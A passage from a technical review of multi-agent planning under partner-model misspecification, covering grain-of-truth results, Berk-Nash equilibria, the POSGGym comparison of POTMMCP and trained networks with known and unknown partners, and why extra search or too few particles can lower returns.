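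The sum posterior would have helped in the 0.7 example. The 0.9 type gains 0.66 points per observation on average and the 0.4 type gains 0.46, so their shares settle near 0.59 and 0.41. The planner then predicts that the partner yields with probability 0.69 and correctly keeps waiting. Splitting belief this way prevents overconfidence about a partner outside the set, but the split remains even when the partner is in the set. If the partner really does yield with probability 0.9, the shares settle near 0.66 and 0.34 and the predicted probability is only 0.73, so the planner never goes and misses a gain of 0.4 per encounter.

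### What the guarantee for known partners requires

Learning works much better when the true policy is in the set. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) shows that players who repeat a game forever come to predict each other accurately if their beliefs about each other are compatible with the strategies they actually use. If they also choose best responses to those beliefs, their play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

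The compatibility condition is absolute continuity, which requires every set of infinite histories with positive probability under the true strategies to have positive probability under the player's beliefs too. This is stronger than requiring the same of finite histories. In the 0.7 example, every finite sequence of yielding and not yielding has positive probability under both types, so the planner never sees anything its beliefs rule out. However, the set of infinite sequences in which the partner yields 70 per cent of the time in the long run has true probability 1, by the law of large numbers, and probability 0 under the planner's beliefs, because one type would yield 90 per cent of the time and the other 40. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and the guarantee does not apply.

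The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to give the true policy some positive prior weight w, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This also limits how much the planner can lose while learning. Write μ(h) for the true probability of the partner's behaviour in history h, and ξ(h) for the probability that the planner's whole mixture of types gives it. Since the true policy is one of the types in the mixture, ξ(h) is at least w μ(h), and therefore

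ln [μ(h) / ξ(h)] ≤ ln(1/w)

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of 1/w on the ratio between the likelihood of the observed actions under the true policy and their likelihood under the planner's mixture, where w is the prior weight on the true policy. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of log ratios, one for each prediction, and its expected value is the sum of the expected KL divergences between the truth and the planner's predictions. The total expected predictive error over the whole interaction is therefore at most ln(1/w) nats, even if the interaction never ends.

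With five equally likely policies, the bound on total error is ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Even if the true policy has a prior weight of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8 nats. In the 0.7 example, by contrast, the error approaches 0.154 nats per observation, so the total keeps growing. Once the planner has settled on the 0.9 type, every ninety observations add another 13.8 nats.

Part of the guarantee still holds when the true policy is not in the set. The same inequality applies to any listed type, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of its best type by at most ln(1/w), where w is now that type's prior weight. In the example, this is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The planner therefore predicts almost as well as the best policy on its list, but the trouble is that it chooses to go if it expects the partner to follow that policy. The bound also covers only predictions of what the partner does,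 so a planner may learn to predict every move and still be wrong about how the partner would respond to an action the planner has never tried.

Absolute continuity is sufficient for convergence, but a weaker condition is enough. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, Sandroni (2000) gives necessary and sufficient conditions, called almost absolute continuity.

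### Can two planners be on each other's lists?

Including the partner's true policy in the set is harder when the partner is also a planner, because its policy is then a best response to its own beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first planner. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any prior over the class. Each policy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. They consider this typical, because a Bayesian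 agent usually has to be more powerful than the agents it models. POTMMCP has the same problem. It acts by searching over a mixture of listed policies, so its behaviour will hardly ever match one of them exactly. If two copies with the same list met, each would almost certainly lie outside the other's prior.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough and the players respond optimally to their own beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends this to an impossibility theorem. For a large class of two-player games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions together. The players must be able to learn to predict the strategies in the set they consider possible, the set must include good responses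 to their beliefs, and the set must be diverse, which roughly means that making a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as swapping two actions, gives another strategy in the set.

Matching pennies illustrates why. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose neither player randomises and each has learned to predict the other. Only one of them can win, so at least one is either predicting wrongly or not playing a best response. Both could randomise evenly instead, but a player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to randomise only when the two sides have exactly equal value. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy that equality.

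Leike and colleagues nevertheless construct a large class with a grain of truth. It contains every policy a computer program can carry out, together with the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. The construction gives all programs access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the oracle. If a program asks which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produces the other, any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers such a question at random, with equal chances, which makes the two outputs equally likely.

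Randomness also lets the construction avoid Nachbar's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the theorem needs a further condition, purity. Every randomising policy in the class must have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some minimum probability. The oracle's class contains randomising policies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because the class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs.

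Even with a grain of truth, a planner may do badly if it also has to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players in matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Each player's prior gives high probability to never receiving a reward again if it departs from its routine, so neither finds it worth experimenting. The second player keeps showing heads, even though switching to tails would increase its reward.

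Their remedy is Thompson sampling. Each player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. The players experiment enough this way to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game. In Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, the players know the game and do not experiment. Wyeth and colleagues report that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to that problem, and they supply one.

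These results show that a suitable class exists, but they don't give a designer a list of policies to use. The oracle is only limit-computable, which means that a program can approach its answers but no one can tell how close it is. The theory also assumes that all players share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people, except perhaps those who share a culture. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy in the set. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. That is encouraging for planners that meet cooperative partners, provided the partners play optimally.

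### When the planner's actions determine its evidence

Berk's theorem applies to what *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls exogenous learning, in which the learner's actions do not affect the data. A planner at an intersection usually does affect its data, because other drivers react to it. The closest policy in the set then depends on the planner's actions, which in turn depend on its beliefs about which policy the other drivers follow.

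Esponda and Pouzo define an equilibrium for this situation and call it a Berk-Nash equilibrium. For a single planner that takes action a with probability σ(a), the divergence of a hypothesis θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a))

Here Q(· | a) is the true distribution of what the planner observes after action a, and Q_θ(· | a) is the distribution that θ predicts. A strategy σ is an equilibrium if it is optimal for some belief that gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest K. Actions that the planner never takes have zero weight in K, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about them without increasing K.

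A wrong belief can sustain itself when the driver responds to the planner. Suppose the driver yields with probability 0.9 when the planner goes and 0.3 when it waits. The planner's list contains one type that yields with probability 0.9 and another that yields with probability 0.3, whatever the planner does. The payoffs are the same as before, so going is truly worth 0.4. With equal prior odds, the planner predicts a 0.6 probability of yielding and values going at −1.4, so it waits. While it waits, it sees the driver yield 30 per cent of the time, which favours the 0.3 type. A lucky run of yielding could still lead it to go, but the chance of this ever happening is at most one in eight. Otherwise it waits forever and forgoes 0.4 at every encounter.

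If the planner had started by going, it would have seen the driver yield 90 per cent of the time and would probably have kept going. Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria. In each, the planner's favoured type perfectly predicts what the planner observes, with K equal to zero, so comparing predictions with observations would reveal no problem.

Planning for the value of information does not help here. HBA explores when it expects an action to reveal something useful about the partner's type. Under every type on this planner's list, the driver yields just as often whether the planner goes or waits, so the planner expects going to reveal nothing more than waiting would. Going would reveal the missing type, which reacts to the planner, but the planner assigns no value to that test because the type is not on its list.

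Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example of an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance. The two performances are independent and the feedback has no effect, so students who did badly the first time tend to do better the second time, and those who did well tend to do worse, by chance. The instructor does not allow for this. If the instructor praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one, the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised ones decline by as much. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some good performances too. In equilibrium the instructor is too critical, and the students' results keep supporting the instructor's mistaken belief.

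Acting on a belief can also undermine it. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2, and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10, and sell 2, so the low price earns more. The monopolist assumes that demand falls along a straight line and considers only lines that are too flat. At a price of 2, the line that fits the sales predicts 10 units at a price of 10, which would earn 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist wants to raise the price. At a price of 10, sales are so low that every line that fits them favours 2, so neither price can last on its own. The only equilibrium is to choose at random, charging 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, with a belief about demand that remains wrong.

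Every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and if the players' behaviour settles, it settles on one of these equilibria. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the analysis of beliefs to cases in which behaviour may never settle.

Esponda and Pouzo's players also treat their environment as stationary and ignore how their actions affect what others do later. This is reasonable for a partner with fixed habits, such as the driver who yields more often when the planner goes, but not for a driver who meets the same cautious planner every morning and gradually stops slowing down. That driver's habits change as the planner's beliefs do, so the planner is fitting fixed types to changing behaviour.

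## How much do returns fall with unknown partners?

A planner loses no return from a wrong belief about its partner if that belief leads to the same action as a correct one, so we can't infer the loss from how far the posterior drifts. The most direct measurement comes from the POSGGym study, in which Schwartz and colleagues ran the same planners with partners from their known policy set and with partners from a different set. Every method they tested in both settings earned less with the unknown partners, and the average losses were on the order of a tenth of the range between the worst and best possible returns. These losses changed the ranking of the methods. A planner guided by a trained network did best overall with known partners, but with unknown partners the network usually did better without the planner.

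### Six test cases

Schwartz and colleagues used five environments from their library. In Cooperative-Reaching, two agents score by arriving at the same goal. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food, some of which is too much for one agent, and in Predator-Prey they hunt together. The other two are the driving task and the pursuit game described earlier. The pursuit game counts as two cases, one with the planner as pursuer and one with the planner as evader, because the roles are so different.

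| Test case | Incentives | Possible states | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative-Reaching | Cooperative | 625 | 5 hand-written | 6 hand-written |
| Driving | Mixed | 8.9 × 10¹² | 5 hand-written | 5 trained |
| Level-Based Foraging | Mixed | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 5 hand-written | 5 trained |
| Predator-Prey | Cooperative | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 hand-written, 2 trained | 6 trained |
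| Pursuit-Evasion, as pursuer | Competitive | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 6 trained | 6 trained |
| Pursuit-Evasion, as evader | Competitive | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 6 trained | 6 trained |

Each case has 10 to 12 partner policies, split into two populations. The planner receives one population as its known policy set and gives each policy in it the same prior probability. It is then paired with one partner, whose policy is drawn at random from either the same population or the other one. The planner has an exact simulator of the environment in both settings. It searches for 0.1, 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds before each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, or 100 in the pursuit game.

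The study compares the four planners described earlier with RL-BR ("reinforcement learning best response"). RL-BR is a neural network that has a memory of past observations and acts without search. In each training episode, it played with a partner drawn at random from the known population, so it learned a single way of playing that does well against the whole mixture. Schwartz and colleagues trained five such networks, with different random seeds, for each population in each case, for a total of sixty. The Combined method is POTMMCP with one of these networks as its search policy.

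The results don't compare RL-BR and the planners at equal computing time. Training one RL-BR network took up to 48 hours on 32 processors and a graphics card, after which it could choose each action almost instantly. A planner needs no such training, but at 20 seconds per move it would take 48 hours to play about 170 episodes of 50 steps. Which method needs less computing time therefore depends on how many episodes the agent will play.

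### What the partners are like

In Driving, the first population consists of the five hand-written drivers from A0 to A100, and the second of five self-play networks. Schwartz and colleagues publish a table of average returns for every pairing of these ten policies, based on 1,000 episodes per pairing. Pairings of two self-play networks average 0.87, near the maximum of about 1, while pairings of two hand-written drivers average 0.61. The lowest return among the hand-written pairings is 0.43, when A100 meets another A100, as expected because A100 never stops for other drivers.

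The hand-written drivers are also harder to drive with. With the best of the ten policies for each partner, the return averages 0.99 across the trained partners and 0.86 across the hand-written ones. For A80 it is only 0.75. A partner who stops too late, or who waits until the other car is out of view, can lower the return even for someone who drives well.

Cooperative-Reaching is different because all eleven policies are hand-written, adapted from earlier research. The risk here is that partners' habits conflict. The policy H3 earns 0.49 or less with any partner from its own population, and exactly 0.00 with H5, so the two never end up at the same goal. H8 earns at least 0.75 with each of the eleven, so a planner that can find H8's way of playing would lose little by misjudging its partner.

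The pursuit game seems to have no such safe choice. One trained network averages 0.62 against one opponent and −0.85 against another from the same population, on a scale from −1 to 1. The game is zero-sum, so each network's successes depend on its opponent's particular weaknesses.

### Why both populations take both roles

If the unknown partners were harder than the known ones, returns would fall even for an agent that had nothing left to learn about its partner. Schwartz and colleagues control for this by running all four combinations of known population and test population, so the agent faces each population once as known partners and once as unknown ones.

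To see why this works, number the populations 0 and 1, and write R(p, q) for the average return of a method that knows population p and meets partners from population q. Suppose that

R(p, q) = m + u(p) + v(q) − d(p, q)

where m is a constant, u(p) is how useful population p is to plan with, v(q) is how easy the partners in q are, and d(p, q) is the cost of having the wrong set, which is zero when p and q are the same. The average return with known partners is half of R(0, 0) + R(1, 1), and with unknown partners it is half of R(0, 1) + R(1, 0). Both averages contain u(0), u(1), v(0) and v(1) once each. When one is subtracted from the other, only half of d(0, 1) + d(1, 0) is left.

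In Driving, measuring the change in return in only one direction, from one population of partners to the other, could be misleading. If a designer picks the policy, out of the ten, with the best average return against the hand-written drivers, the choice is the trained policy RL4, whose average rises from 0.81 with those drivers to 0.91 with the trained ones. The best choice against the trained drivers is RL1, which averages 0.97 with them and 0.81 with the hand-written ones, a loss of 0.17. The average over the two directions is a loss of 0.03. Most of the apparent gain in one direction and the large apparent loss in the other came from the difference in difficulty between the two populations.

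The cancellation is exact only if the effects add up as in the formula. It also gives a single average for the two directions, and Schwartz and colleagues plot this average in their main results. A planner that knows only hand-written drivers and then meets trained ones might lose much less return than in the reverse case, or much more, and the averages would look the same.

### Returns with known partners

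With known partners, more search generally brought higher returns, as expected from POTMMCP's convergence theorem. The exception was in Level-Based Foraging, where the Combined method got worse with more search because its sampled guesses about the starting situation were so rarely right. To compare methods across all six cases, Schwartz and colleagues rescaled the returns in each case so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest, then averaged them. On this average, POTMMCP caught up with RL-BR at 20 seconds per move, and the Combined method, given enough time, did better than either.

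Results varied by environment and role. POTMMCP beat RL-BR in Driving and Predator-Prey and matched it in Cooperative-Reaching and as the pursuer. No planner without a trained network did as well as RL-BR in Level-Based Foraging or as the evader.

For Driving, Schwartz and colleagues also report how the episodes ended. The figures for the planners are for 20 seconds of search:

| Outcome | POTMMCP | Combined | IPOMCP | RL-BR |
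|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.98% | 4.14% |
| Ran out of time | 0.00% | 0.03% | 1.56% | 2.74% |
| Reached the destination | 99.88% | 99.51% | 97.46% | 93.12% |

RL-BR crashed about 34 times as often as POTMMCP, although it had trained with these partners. If an arrival counts as 1, a crash as −1 and a timeout as 0, POTMMCP averages 0.998 and RL-BR 0.890, and about three quarters of that difference comes from the crashes. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that the crashes happen in situations that were rare in training. RL-BR can't improve its policy when such a situation comes up, whereas a planner can work out the consequences of its actions before it moves. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check directly whether the situations before the crashes were rare. The Combined method, which searches with the same networks, crashed about a ninth as often as the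 networks alone, which suggests that searching at the moment of decision prevents most of these crashes.

Planning as the evader is hard because the safe place is many steps away and the evader is penalised if it is seen. A search that stops short of the safe place finds no reward for going there, so the planner concentrates on staying out of the pursuer's sight. Consistent with this, the planners' episodes were longer than RL-BR's, by a much wider margin than in any other case. Learning to head for the safe place was also hard for the network, which needed a billion training steps as evader, ten times as many as for the pursuer. The planners' low returns as evader are therefore little evidence about their model of the partner, which was correct.

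### Returns with unknown partners

RL-BR, IPOMCP, POTMMCP and the Combined method all earned lower returns when the partner came from the other population. Schwartz and colleagues report these losses only in a plot, on the common scale from 0 to 1. The largest of the four average losses appears from the axis to be around 0.1, and is certainly below 0.15. A loss of 0.1 is considerable, because the average returns were roughly between 0.4 and 0.8.

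The plots for the individual cases allow another rough comparison. Their axes fit the curves closely, so the highest labelled mark indicates about how well the best method did at its best search time:

| Test case | Best return, known partners | Best return, unknown partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative-Reaching | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Driving | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Predator-Prey | 0.9 | 0.7 |
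| Pursuit-Evasion, as pursuer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pursuit-Evasion, as evader | 0.6 | 0.2 |

These readings may be off by the distance between two marks, which is 0.1 or less in most cases and 0.2 for the evader. The best method may also differ between the columns. Even so, the loss from not knowing the partner clearly varied a great deal between cases. In Cooperative-Reaching, the best method lost almost nothing, which is consistent with there being a policy that works with everyone. Returns in the pursuit game range from −1 to 1, so a drop of 0.4 there is a fifth of the range, about the same as in Predator-Prey, even though the drops in the pursuit game look the largest. This agrees with Schwartz and colleagues, who saw similar trends whether incentives were cooperative, mixed or competitive, and attribute the differences mainly to how large each environment is and how far ahead an agent must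 plan.

Returns fell more for some methods than for others. At 20 seconds per move, POTMMCP matched RL-BR on average with known partners but fell behind it with unknown ones, so its return must have fallen more. The Combined method's return also fell more than RL-BR's, since it was ahead with known partners and lost that lead with unknown ones. In four of the six cases, the Combined method did worse than RL-BR alone, so adding 20 seconds of search per move to the trained network lowered the return.

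The planners as a group did no better than RL-BR, and sometimes worse, in five of the six cases. Their returns sometimes rose with search time and sometimes levelled off or fell, and the Combined method's average fell slightly. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccurate beliefs, because a planner with the wrong partner model also misestimates the world state.

POTMMCP's loss is harder to interpret than IPOMCP's, because IPOMCP uses its list of partners only for predictions, while POTMMCP also uses it to shape its search policy. When the partner comes from the other population, POTMMCP has both wrong predictions and a search policy suited to different partners. The study has no test that separates these effects, such as one in which POTMMCP keeps its search policy but receives the correct partner model, or the reverse.

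Given these results, the choice between methods depends on how often the partner will be a known one. As an invented example, suppose the Combined method earns 0.05 more than RL-BR with known partners and 0.02 less with unknown ones. Combined is then the better choice if more than two in seven partners are known. If the two figures were swapped, more than five in seven would have to be known. The published curves are too coarse to supply real figures, but a designer could estimate them for a particular task with the public experiment code.

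### A wrong list or no list?

Schwartz and colleagues found that POMCP and INTMCP, which plan without a population of possible partner policies, generally did worse than methods that used the wrong population, even though a wrong population lowers returns a lot. POMCP uses a random partner model and INTMCP a recursive one, and the study tested both only as cases of a wrong model.

IPOMCP and POMCP are the best pair to compare for this question because they choose their own actions in the same way but differ in whether the simulated partner follows a listed policy or acts at random. INTMCP is harder to judge because it divides its simulations among several search trees, so it may have done badly because it had too little search time, even where its model of the partner was reasonable.

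Planning with the wrong list of partner policies would be expected to work better here than assuming that the partner picks one of five actions at random at every step. All five hand-written drivers take the shortest route to their destination, and the trained drivers have also learned to reach theirs. A planner that knows only one group will therefore be wrong about when a driver from the other group stops, but right that the driver is heading for a destination. The ranking might have been different if the real partners had been erratic or had reasoned explicitly about the planner.

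### How far the results carry over

The confidence intervals in the plots mainly reflect variation in returns between episodes and, where networks are involved, between training runs. They do not cover the choice of populations. Each case has only two populations, so it has only two moves from known to unknown partners. The whole study has twelve such moves, four of them in the same pursuit game, so counts such as "four of six" and "five of six" rest on few independent cases. A third population in each environment would allow six moves instead of two and would show how much the loss depends on the populations.

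The evaluation also didn't measure how different the populations are, but the tables of average returns give a rough indication. In Cooperative-Reaching, each of the eleven policies earns almost the same return with the known policy H1 as with the unknown policy H7; the difference is at most 0.11. For H5 and H6, which also come from different populations, it is at most 0.15. In Driving, the most similar pair from different populations, A40 and RL3, differs by up to 0.24. Similar returns don't prove similar behaviour, but some of the unknown policies in Cooperative-Reaching may behave much like known ones, which could be another reason why the best return there barely fell.

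*JaxAHT* (2026), a library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, describes partners more systematically. For most of its teammates, it estimates the best achievable return by training an agent specially for that teammate and then testing every such agent with every teammate. This separates partners that are hard for every agent from those that are hard only for an agent with the wrong habits. The library also compares what happens during the episodes, because two teammates that behave much alike may still call for different trained responses if those responses are brittle. Similar measurements for the POSGGym populations would allow the loss in return to be plotted against distance from the known set, which is currently recorded only as "in-distribution" or "out-of-distribution".

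The study also holds several things fixed that would vary in practice. The prior is always uniform, so the results don't show whether better weights on the same policies would have reduced the losses. There is always one partner, although the library supports up to ten agents and the number of type combinations grows quickly with each added agent. The partners may react to what they see within an episode, but they do not learn from one encounter to the next. The environment simulator is perfect, so the results are probably optimistic for a real road.

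Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers would change with other populations, and that a larger or more varied known population might narrow the gap. They still expect their overall conclusions to hold. They argue that most of these conclusions compare methods that faced the same populations, and that they deliberately chose policies with varied returns, several of them from earlier research. They add that the planners' beliefs were less accurate with unknown partners in nearly every case, which suggests a cause that doesn't depend on particular populations.

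The argument from comparisons is convincing on partner difficulty, because the swapped design controls for it. It is weaker on how much the unknown partners differ from the known ones. With more similar partners, the Combined method might have kept its lead over RL-BR, and with less similar ones, the planners with a wrong list might have fallen behind those without a list. The belief measurements support the direction of the effect, since a planner is generally unlikely to benefit from mispredicting its partner. The size of the loss and the best method could still change with the partner populations.

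As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. Schwartz and colleagues presented the same experiments, with the same conclusions, at a workshop in 2024, and the study is also part of Schwartz's doctoral thesis, *Towards Scalable Planning in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Environments*. Both report the same set of runs, so they add no new evidence.

The closest recent result covers only trained agents. *NestRL* (2026) proposes a method for training agents to work with people who adapt to them, and tests it in Level-Based Foraging. Three kinds of agent played with three non-adaptive partners and ten held-out adaptive partners. Each agent played 500 episodes with the held-out group. All three agents succeeded in 94 or 95 per cent of episodes with the non-adaptive partners. With the held-out partners, the agent trained by the new method succeeded in 86 per cent,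 a generalist agent in 58 per cent, and LIAM, an agent that learns to infer what its partner is doing, in 46 per cent.

The generalist and LIAM lost 37 and 48 percentage points, much more than the average losses in the POSGGym study, while the agent trained by the new method lost only 8. The two studies measure different things, however, because the held-out partners in *NestRL* were adaptive as well as new. *NestRL* also did not repeat the test with the two groups of partners swapped, so part of the drop may come from held-out partners that are harder to work with. The test does show that agents that score nearly the same with one group of partners can differ by 40 percentage points with another, so a designer could not have chosen among these three from their scores with the non-adaptive partners alone.

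## Why can more search make things worse?

Extra search time normally helps a planner because more simulations give better estimates of each action's value. But these estimates are for the situation the planner believes it is in, which may not be the real one. Schwartz and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why more search did not reliably help with unknown partners in the POSGGym study.

### From a wrong policy to a wrong state

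Suppose the planner is waiting at an intersection where a parked van blocks its view of the other road. It last saw the other car just short of the crossing. Every driver on its list would stay there with probability 0.9 at each step, but the real driver stays with probability 0.1. After two steps without a view, the planner assigns probability 0.81 to the other car still being there, when the true probability is 0.01. If going is worth 1 when the other car has stayed and −1 when it has moved, the planner estimates the value of going as 0.62, when the true value is −0.98.

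Each simulation samples one possible situation, so the estimate of 0.62 is noisy at first. Its typical error is about 0.08 after 100 simulations and 0.008 after 10,000. The extra simulations remove most of the noise, but the planner's value is still 1.60 too high.

The belief update that Schwartz and colleagues give for POTMMCP shows where the error enters. Let a be the planner's action and x the partner's, and let y and z be what the planner and the partner then observe. The new belief is

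b′(s′, π, hxz) = β π(x | h) Z(y, z | s′, a, x) Σₛ T(s, ⟨a, x⟩, s′) b(s, π, h)

Here b is the old belief over states, partner policies and partner histories, and β makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the POSGGym experiments T and Z were exact, so a wrong list of policies could introduce errors only through π(x | h). But because π(x | h) multiplies the other factors, the planner gives too much probability to the states that the listed policies would have led to, and the next update starts from this distorted belief.

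How much this matters depends on how much the planner can see. In the 2023 version of the pursuit game, each agent receives six yes-or-no signals per step. Four report nearby walls, one reports whether the opponent is in view, and one whether it is within two squares. When the last two are "no", the pursuer's estimate of the evader's position depends heavily on its model of how evaders move.

### What the belief measurements show

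At each step of an episode, Schwartz and colleagues recorded the probability that the planner's belief assigned to the true state of the game, for both POTMMCP and the Combined method. This probability was lower with unknown partners in every environment except Level-Based Foraging, where it was low with known partners too. The difference was significant for large parts of the episodes. For the Combined method, they also measured the probability assigned to the partner's true action, which was generally much lower with unknown partners.

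The gap in state accuracy was especially clear at long search times. This fits the proposed chain of errors, because the planner uses more particles when it searches longer, and more particles bring its belief closer to what Bayes' rule would give. That belief is the best available estimate of the true situation if the list of partner policies is right, but adding particles cannot correct the false assumption in a wrong list.

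The measurements support each step in this explanation, but they don't prove that one step causes the next. Wrong action predictions, wrong state beliefs and lower returns appeared together when the partner changed, and no test corrected only one of them. The probability of the exact true state is also a strict measure. A belief that places the other car one square from its real position scores zero, even if the best action is the same for both positions.

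### How search overrides a good search policy

A wrong belief may do little harm if the planner follows a good search policy, such as a network trained by reinforcement learning. In POTMMCP and the Combined method, the PUCT rule makes the planner follow its search policy less closely as the number of simulations grows. The rule adds a bonus to each action's average return, based partly on the search policy's preferences between actions. The search policy also influences the average returns, because the planner evaluates new nodes with the policy's value function or with rollouts of the policy. But those evaluations start from situations in the planner's belief, so they don't correct a wrong belief.

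Take the exploration constant from the experiments, c = 1.25, and leave out the uniform mixing, so that λ = 0. For an action with search-policy probability 0.8 and half of the visits, the bonus after N simulations is

1.25 × 0.8 × √N / (1 + N/2)

This is about 0.20 after 100 simulations and 0.02 after 10,000.

Suppose waiting is the better action, and the search policy gives probability 0.8 to waiting and 0.2 to going. The planner's wrong belief makes its average return for going 0.05 higher than for waiting. If these averages stay constant, PUCT spends about 72 of the first 100 simulations on waiting, so a planner that stops there will wait. The two actions have equal visit counts after about 900 simulations. After 10,000, waiting has only about 19 per cent of the visits, so the planner goes. If the false advantage were 0.10, about 225 simulations would be enough to change the decision.

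When the belief is correct, the same mechanism lets search improve on the network. In the driving task, for example, the Combined method crashed far less often than the networks alone. The visit counts do not indicate whether the planner is correcting its search policy or making it worse.

Other ways of choosing the final action keep the search policy's influence from fading. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, describe a planner that chooses its action probabilities to maximise expected value minus a penalty for moving away from its prior policy. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence between the two, and the solution is

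π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp[Q(a) / τ]

where ρ is the prior policy and Q(a) the estimated value of the action. In the example, with τ = 0.1, the odds in favour of waiting are 4 × e^(−0.5), or about 2.4 to 1, however many simulations the planner runs. Going would need an estimated advantage of more than 0.14 to win. The drawback is that a planner with a correct belief would also pass up real advantages smaller than this. Solinas and colleagues tested the planner only on single-agent problems, so it is not known how well the penalty would protect against a wrong partner model.

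### When the list is right but the particles are too few

A belief can be wrong for two reasons. Misspecification means the partner's policy is missing from the list, so even an exact calculation would give the wrong answer. Approximation error means the planner has too few particles to represent the exact answer. Search overrides the search policy in the same way in both cases.

Level-Based Foraging shows the effect of approximation error by itself. After the planner's first observation, about 5 million starting states are still possible. The planner had 12 particles at the shortest search time and 2,320 at the longest. If all the starting states were equally likely, the chance of having the true one among 2,320 particles would be about one in 2,200. An even chance would require about 3.5 million particles. At the study's rate of 116 particles per second of search, generating that many would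 take more than eight hours per move.

Later observations can't correct the omission, because many features of the state are fixed for the whole episode. If no particle starts with the right value for one of these features, the planner will never consider that value. Schwartz and colleagues found that the Combined method's belief gave the true state a probability near zero at first and always below 0.04, even with known partners. The method's returns fell as search time grew. Longer searches used more particles, which improved the belief somewhat, but apparently not enough to offset the weaker influence of the trained network.

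In the pursuit game, where the evader knows the exact starting state, the Combined method improved with search time against known partners, even though the task requires planning many steps ahead. This supports the explanation that poor beliefs caused the decline in Level-Based Foraging. A direct test would have kept the search time fixed and increased only the number of particles.

Search can also do harm when there is no partner. In one of the single-agent problems that Solinas and colleagues tested, an agent moves along a line and can locate itself well only near a light. In the harder version, their trained policy network earned 13.9 by itself and 13.0 with search. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. They suggest that each search compared actions using noisy value estimates from a few situations, whereas the network had averaged out this noise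 over many searches during training. A decline with more search is therefore not enough to show that a planner has the wrong partner model.

### Why unexpected partners use up particles

Particles also become depleted during an episode. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) defines particle depletion as a state in which a few particles hold most of the weight. POTMMCP's particles all have equal weight, so depletion leaves many copies of a few originals. *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) calls this impoverishment and explains that it gets worse with each round of filtering, because every new particle comes from one that survived the last round.

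An unexpected partner speeds this up. Suppose the planner has 2,320 particles and makes an observation that its belief gave probability 0.001. On average, only about two particles will match. They may match for the wrong reason, because the filter keeps any combination of listed policy and hidden state that explains the observation. For example, if a driver who has seen the planner's car pulls out earlier than any listed policy would, the surviving particles may be those in which the driver has not seen it.

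The planner then has to replace the particles it has lost by rejection sampling, keeping only simulated steps that reproduce the real observation. Schwartz and colleagues chose this method because it needs only a simulator, whereas a weighted filter needs a formula for the probability of each observation. The drawback is that it is slow when the observation is unlikely. If the belief gives probability q(o) to observation o, the planner needs 1/q(o) attempts on average for each particle it keeps. When observations really occur with probabilities p(o), the expected number of attempts per particle is

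Σₒ p(o) / q(o)

If the belief is correct, p and q are equal and the sum is the number of possible observations. With two observations, the sum is 2, even if one of them is very rare. But if the belief gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 while each really occurs half the time, the sum is about 500. Filling a set of 2,320 particles would then take about 1.2 million attempts instead of 4,640. A planner that must move within seconds may have to continue with a much smaller set, so misspecification also increases the approximation error.

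A common remedy is particle injection, which adds new particles that match the recent actions and observations. Injection can restore a starting state or listed policy that has no particles left, but it cannot add a policy that was never on the list.

### Can a planner learn beliefs that transfer to new partners?

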